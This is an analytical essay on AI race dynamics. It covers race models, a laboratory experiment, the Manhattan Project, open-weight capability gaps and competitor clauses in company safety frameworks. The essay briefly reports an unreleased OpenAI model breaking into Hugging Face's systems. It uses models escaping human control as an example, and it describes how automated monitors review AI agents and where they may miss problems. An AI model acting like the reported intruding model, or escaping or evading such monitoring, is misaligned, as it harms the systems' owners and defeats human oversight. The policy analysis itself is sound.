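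Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model take the fewest risks when they don't know any team's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Teams that know the race is close can see that cutting corners could change who wins.

The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows µ or e for a real race. The teams in the model also choose their safety levels only once and can't respond to each other's choices. Later work relaxes these assumptions and gets a different result on knowledge.

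### Luck and dangerous laggards

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Their two states also trade safety for performance, but the better performer only has a better chance of winning. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

**e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))**

where e is the base of natural logarithms and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2 in performance, a state wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 77% at m = 6. As m grows without limit the leader always wins, which is the assumption of Armstrong and colleagues.

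Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In their main comparison, public knowledge becomes the safer of the two when decisiveness (m) falls below about 6. Luck then matters more, so a small cut in safety no longer secures victory, and two states that know they are level have less reason to make one. States that know they are far apart compete less in any case. Keeping every state ignorant even of its own capability is still at least as safe as letting each know only its own.

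The older model also assumes a team that falls behind can do no harm. When capabilities are public, the leader always wins, so only the leader's carelessness affects the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, instead lets states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In its model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back unless it catches up. But a capable and very hostile laggard will risk deploying a version it doesn't understand, and with such a laggard the shared risk falls if it catches up. A close race can therefore be safer, contrary to s = Δ/e.

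### Races that can slow down

In several models from 2026, companies can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

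If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down even if the other kept racing. In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. Competition therefore doesn't make recklessness inevitable, even between firms that care only about profit.

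Openness makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about openness because the teams in their model could use information to calculate how much safety to give up, but not to reward a rival for slowing down.

Seeing clearly what a rival is doing does not always prevent disaster. *Racing to Ruin* adds the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever happens. If each firm thinks this is likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When firms trust each other moderately, detecting a rival's stop sooner can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

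Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much racing speeds up AI development. In the model, three labs move from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a published scenario, and the estimated benefit of the limit depends heavily on them.

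A lab that adopts the limit alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. This supports the companies' complaint that a lone pause accomplishes little, and also the case for a rule that binds all of them.

### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. Each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or choose unsafe development, move one and a half steps and earn more money. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

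Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to. Players apparently responded more to what their opponent did than to the level of risk.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but the main estimate was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without it). The researchers looked for both patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment should check them. Setbacks in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too.

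### The bomb after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a historical test of what happens when a feared rival turns out to be far behind. Many of its scientists joined because they thought Germany might get the bomb first. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project at the end of that year because his reason for joining had gone.

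Almost everyone else stayed. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. The Americans tested a bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. Albert Einstein regretted having warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. He said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

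Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a team with such a large lead would take every precaution. The project did not slow down, but Japan gave it another reason to hurry, a factor the model leaves out. The case is therefore better evidence about resets than about the trade-off between speed and care. By the time the original threat was gone, the project had a second purpose, a large staff and a nearly finished product, and nobody was responsible for asking whether it should continue.

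The evidence on how careful the physicists were is mixed. Edward Teller, one of them, had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues took the danger seriously enough to do the calculations, found it very unlikely, and accepted the remaining risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that some of them stayed worried until after the test.

### Measuring the distance to a rival

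A rule tied to a rival's progress needs a measure of how close the rival is. Much of the public evidence compares closed models, which only their developers can run, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, when the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap was 93 days.

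Even on a single index, the size of the gap depends on which date is used. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Measured to that date, the gap was 52 days.

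The choice of test matters more. The research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its broad index of capabilities shows an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on the public questions.

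Suppose a company plans to shorten its tests when an open-weight rival comes within four months of it. It would shorten them if it used Raschka's figure, but not if it used Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity. The right measure depends on what the tests are for. If they guard against misuse by hackers, the company should use the gap in hacking ability. It should also choose the measure in advance, so that it can't later pick the one that makes its rival look closest.

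All of these figures exclude unreleased models. They are also of little use for judging the race between the leading closed developers, which is much tighter. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on Epoch AI's broad index. If s = Δ/e describes these companies at all, they face pressure to give up safety mainly from each other.

Public alarm can also be a poor guide to how close a rival is. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that when Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, analysts thought it could narrow the American lead within "weeks". By Raschka's measure, that model was 95 days behind when its weights came out. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, with e = 1, a leader who is 0.6 ahead but believes the lead is 0.1 would run a 90% risk of disaster instead of 40%.

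### Racing against a careless rival

The best argument for racing is that somebody worse might win. Suppose a careful developer has a 40% chance of finishing first at its normal pace and a 90% chance if it rushes. If it wins, its AI causes a disaster in 10% of cases at the normal pace and 30% if rushed. If its rival wins, the rival's AI causes one in 80% of cases. The total risk of disaster is then 52% at the normal pace and 35% if the careful developer rushes. With the other invented numbers held fixed, rushing is safer whenever the rival's risk is above 46%.

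Some rivals do take less care, at least in preventing misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that was a few months behind the best American ones. The model refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks.

Critics reply that the rival will speed up too. If the race then becomes even, the total risk in the example rises to 55%, higher than if the careful developer had never rushed. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that hedging one side considers reasonable can look like aggression to the other. Both may then rush, each believing the other is the careless one.

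Racing also leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if progress doubles in speed, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it. They therefore expect less safety research to be done before AI reaches any given level of capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy, makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and may be won by whoever is most willing to abandon precautions.

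The argument for racing also assumes that finishing first stops the rival from doing harm. That may be true if the first powerful AI gives its owner a decisive advantage, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. It is not true of a model like GLM-5.2, which anyone can download no matter how far ahead the leader is. A lead of a few months over such a model is useful mainly as time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws before more people can exploit them. A company that gets its lead by skipping tests exposes the public first to its own untested model and then to the rival's.

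## AI company safety rules that depend on competitors

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards they will apply to a model that has them. Several frameworks also contain competitor clauses, which make the care a company promises depend on how far ahead it is, as in the race models, or on how careful its rivals are.

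The clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline such as a world without AI, the company's previous model or a rival's model. If a rival's model already helps people make weapons, a company that uses it as the baseline can argue that its own model adds little danger. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, published by the London research nonprofit GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, openly or by implication.

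### How Anthropic's clause widened

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a new level of dangerous ability before the matching safeguards were ready. The only exception that depended on rivals was for an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

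The October 2024 version dropped the emergency requirement. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, instead of consulting governments first. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also from GovAI, Williams and Freund call this an escape clause that made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

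Before version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic planned strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if its rivals were careless. It now plans weaker safeguards and commits to stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or its rivals adopt them too. Version 3.0 moved the most demanding safeguards, including security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also removed the language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

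Anthropic rewrote its rule shortly before the rule might have applied. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write a detailed case explaining how it had controlled the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold. The company still reports on the same danger, and it had openly said that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

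### When Anthropic promises to delay

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. An appendix sets out three scenarios, and the two that involve delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research is a plausible cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

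| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
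| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of the scenarios covers a close race with a careless rival. For such cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". It made this discretion explicit in April 2026, after readers pointed out that version 3.0 was unclear, and called the change a clarification. Anthropic's firm promises therefore don't cover the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger.

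The second scenario is also demanding, because a single careless competitor would rule it out. If five rivals were close and each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, all five would have them only about a third of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival.

In the first scenario, a company that is three months ahead and stops work will lose its lead in about three months if its rival keeps going. Its promise to delay applies only while it is ahead, so the promise then lapses, whether or not the company has solved the safety problem. Anthropic has in effect promised to use its lead to work on safety, which is useful but much weaker than a promise to wait until the model is safe.

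The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first. The commitment lapses even without a rival release if a competitor is close enough that Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in an area it tracks, such as hacking or biological weapons, if a rival develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" ability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI summarised four conditions when it announced the change. It would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge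 that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI promised to share information to support the claim that its safeguards were still more protective.

These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause. But the promise to stay more protective than a rival is a weak limit by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 90 on some scale and the rival's scored 20, OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 21 and still keep the promise. Most of the protection comes from the condition about overall risk, which depends on what OpenAI considers a meaningful increase.

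Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 and argued instead, in the new version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, that some measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It also allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This exception is reasonable if thieves could download an equally good model anyway. Google updated the framework in April 2026 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). According to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update raised the security standard for misuse risks but still relied on the company's internal judgement.

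Meta's February 2025 framework defined a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be necessary for the catastrophe, so neither model's risk would count as critical.

OpenAI's clause is probably still in force, though perhaps not for long. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting it. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, and it appears not to have published a replacement for the 2025 Preparedness Framework.

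No company appears to have publicly invoked the clause that lets it loosen its safety rules. In both February and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. OpenAI may already have had grounds to use its clause. It has treated its models as High in hacking ability since February 2026, and a close rival, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking tasks in one test. But OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each launch.

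Anthropic, however, rewrote its policy in anticipation of careless rivals, so it didn't need to invoke a clause. A rewritten policy becomes the normal rule, so it doesn't prompt people to ask when it should end, as a temporary exception would.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic's main reason for making its safety rules depend on competitors is a collective action problem, in which one developer's restraint achieves little unless others join in. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

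When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, it gave more reasons for the change, based on its experience with the old policy. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted slowly. Finally, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models, since the research institute RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

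Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledges that the biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause. He stresses how much effort the existing safeguards took and doubts that sufficient regulation is coming. Anthropic also argues that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

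The point about incentives is sound, but the new policy also creates a bad incentive. A company that wants to avoid a delay now benefits from concluding that its rivals are close or careless. That conclusion is easier to reach and harder for outsiders to check because it is about another company's model.

A company can sometimes slow down without waiting for its competitors, at least for a short time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed its work that summer. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, had reached the Critical level in hacking. For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of the training of models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned run of that kind, which it restarted on 28 August,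 once new safety requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of hacking risks.

OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and it still planned to release Astra soon afterwards. Its example suggests that companies could promise short delays without a competitor clause. But a delay of weeks doesn't show that a company could survive a delay of a year, which is closer to what Anthropic fears.

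### Problems with using a rival as the baseline

Before loosening its safeguards, a company has to establish that a rival's model has crossed a threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that loosening will not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues find serious problems with each step.

Companies struggle to measure the abilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed stricter safeguards, but applied them as a precaution. A company assessing a rival's model may have to rely on the rival's publicity, which can be exaggerated. The rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them secret and a model's answers don't reveal everything its developer did before release. Competitive pressure may also make a company too ready to believe that its rival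 is careless.

Small errors in how companies judge each other's safeguards can compound. Suppose two companies both score 100 on an invented scale of safeguards, and each underestimates the other by 20%. The first believes its rival is at 80 and drops to 81, just above that. The rival then puts the first company at about 65 and drops to 66, and the first responds by dropping to 54. Each believes throughout that it is the more careful company. OpenAI's promise to share evidence about its safeguards could stop this decline, but only if the other company trusted the evidence.

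Even a company with perfect information can add danger by matching a careless rival. Loosening its safeguards against misuse makes no difference only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon, but only 40 know that an obscure model would provide it and are able to run it. If a famous company lowers its safeguards to match, the other 60 can get help too.

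The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second careless chatbot hurts additional people. The risk of losing control of a model also grows with each careless company. If each company's model independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2% with two models and nearly 6% with six. The sixth careless company therefore adds almost as much risk as the first.

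Williams and colleagues also expect the practice to erode standards. One careless developer could lead several others to loosen their safeguards at once, so the least responsible company would set the standard for all. Standards could also erode gradually. If companies accept any change that raises the total risk by no more than 5%, 15 such changes could more than double it.

Companies in other industries seldom reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so designers compare themselves with good practice instead of the worst operator. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguards is similar.

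Courts might also reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who got cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. An AI company that removed a safeguard it had previously applied would also find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

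These objections don't rule out every comparison with a rival. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. If anyone can download a well-known model that answers a dangerous question, another company's refusal to answer it protects very little. The comparison is most defensible for misuse, and for rival models that outsiders can test. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also appears to accept comparisons with open models for security risks, though its position on other safety risks is less clear.

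### GovAI's judgement of version 3.0

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They became more positive after studying it. Anthropic had weakened its commitments for future models but had not lowered any existing safeguard, and it still promised to maintain those it had introduced in May 2025 against chemical and biological weapons.

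Williams and Freund also valued the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In them, the company must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, including for some models it uses only internally. They said no other leading developer did this in a structured way. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company would probably break. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have used the escape clause instead, which would have given it a reason to argue that its added risk was small even if it wasn't.

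Their remaining concerns are serious. A pause would have been a believable sign of danger because it would have been costly. A report that admits high risk while defending a release would probably get less attention. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments but not the added openness. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Anthropic changed its plans but did not lower any existing safeguard, which is an important point in its favour. However, the commitments it weakened concern models that could automate AI research or attract state-backed thieves. The present safeguards were meant for less capable models, so keeping them unchanged could still leave a future model with too little protection.

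### How far the comparison with air defence holds

AI companies have weaker evidence about the threat than air defence commanders do. A commander can compare radars within seconds, while a company has to guess at rivals' unreleased models and secret safeguards. A company also gains more directly from a high threat estimate, because it may be able to release a product sooner.

The burden of proof differs too. OpenAI must confirm the change before it lowers its safeguards, so its clause resembles air defence, where "weapons tight" is the normal status. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay only when there is clear or strong evidence for one of the scenarios, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. In the harbour, an equivalent rule would guarantee the officer's approval only when the commander could show that no raid was coming.

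The clauses set permissions less precisely than air defence orders, which can differ by sector and type of target. OpenAI's clause has some of this precision, because it lets the company loosen safeguards only in the area where the rival is careless. But neither company gives a measure of "comparable" safeguards or a "significant" lead. A rival's progress, like a red air defence warning, does not automatically loosen safeguards, so much depends on who makes that decision.

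Anthropic's policy assigns authority better than air defence does, where an imminent attack can push decisions down to junior officers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. The company must also explain how its models compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic can move the decision upwards because the decision can take weeks. However, the people who assess the rivals work for the company that benefits from the assessment.

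These rules are weakest on restoring safeguards once they have been lowered. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's 2024 clause set a date for doing so. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's promises to delay could apply again if it regained a clear lead or its rivals became more careful, and it could notice either change through its regular Risk Reports. Still, none of the looser arrangements expires automatically. A company can restore the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that others have downloaded or weapon instructions that a user has already copied.

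The harbour gun stops an attack when it destroys a drone, but a company that weakens its safeguards does nothing to its rival's model. The company gains time, money or customers, and may later use its position to make AI safer, but that benefit is indirect and uncertain. The loss from waiting, which the expected-loss rule takes into account, is much harder to estimate for a company than for the harbour, and many of the people a wrong decision would harm are outside the company.

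The clauses govern safeguards, development and release, and do not directly set what a running model may do without human approval. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, for example, doesn't determine whether a model may delete a company's files without asking. Strictly speaking, then, competitor clauses are not a form of threat-conditioned autonomy. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons was closer to the subject, because it limited what a model could do alone, however urgent the need.

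One part of Anthropic's policy even becomes stricter as outside danger grows. The security it recommends for AI models across the industry increases with the power of the strongest likely thieves who are not bound by credible safety rules.

### Human review of AI agents inside the companies

Competition might still affect autonomy in another way, if companies in a hurry let their own AI agents work with less human review. There is little direct evidence for this. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its monitoring had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest uses of its models and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It did not say that competition had caused the gap, and it then expanded the monitoring.

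A competitive motive is plausible because review is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing power being monitored, and says that tighter security has caused great cost and delay. Anthropic's policy requires the company to report on any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but this requirement doesn't tie the amount of human approval to what rivals are doing.

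Much of OpenAI's review is now automatic. Detectors monitor the model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a better default than a supervised weapon's, which is to attack unless someone stops it. But people mainly examine what the software flags, much as Patriot operators managed by exception, so they may never learn of a problem it misses.

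To find out whether competition reduces human review, researchers would need to know what share of agents' actions a person approved each month, and whether that share fell after rivals released new models. Companies could publish this figure without revealing much about their technology. A falling share wouldn't by itself prove that competition was the cause, since companies might have reduced review because their agents had become more reliable.

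### Outside checks and common rules

Outside assessors could improve the threat signal. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments include disclosing conflicts of interest and settling disputes. If several developers accepted such assessors and published the results, each could learn how careful the others were without asking them to reveal secrets.

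Anthropic requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The rules for choosing reviewers are good, since neither the reviewers nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. But the 30 days for public comments start at about the time the board receives the report, so the company could act before the reviewers have finished. Anthropic says it will try to have the review completed first, and may later require this.

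Verification would help most with mistakes like the spiral of underestimates, but it wouldn't help with a rival that really is careless. If the companies had perfect information about such a rival, OpenAI could invoke its clause with more confidence, and Anthropic's promises to delay still wouldn't apply in a close race.

Regulation that applies to all companies addresses that problem more directly, because it can set a minimum that none may go below. Anthropic considers this the best solution. It wants third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, with similar standards across countries. Williams and Freund reply that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

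California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish safety frameworks. This makes competitor clauses visible, but it doesn't by itself set a minimum level of safeguards, and a company whose framework allows it could still weaken its safeguards to match a careless rival's. A law could close this gap by requiring some safeguards regardless of what rivals do, and by requiring a regulator's approval before a company loosens any others because of competition.

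Some rivals would remain outside the regulator's reach, such as a foreign developer whose model anyone can download. The regulator could then judge whether that model justified weaker safeguards at home, and for how long. Companies would supply evidence, but none could release a model sooner by deciding for itself that a competitor was careless. Hart and Goldwater recommended the same separation for missile warnings. It is more practical here because a regulator has weeks to decide, not minutes, but the regulator would have to decide quickly enough that companies did not lose months waiting.
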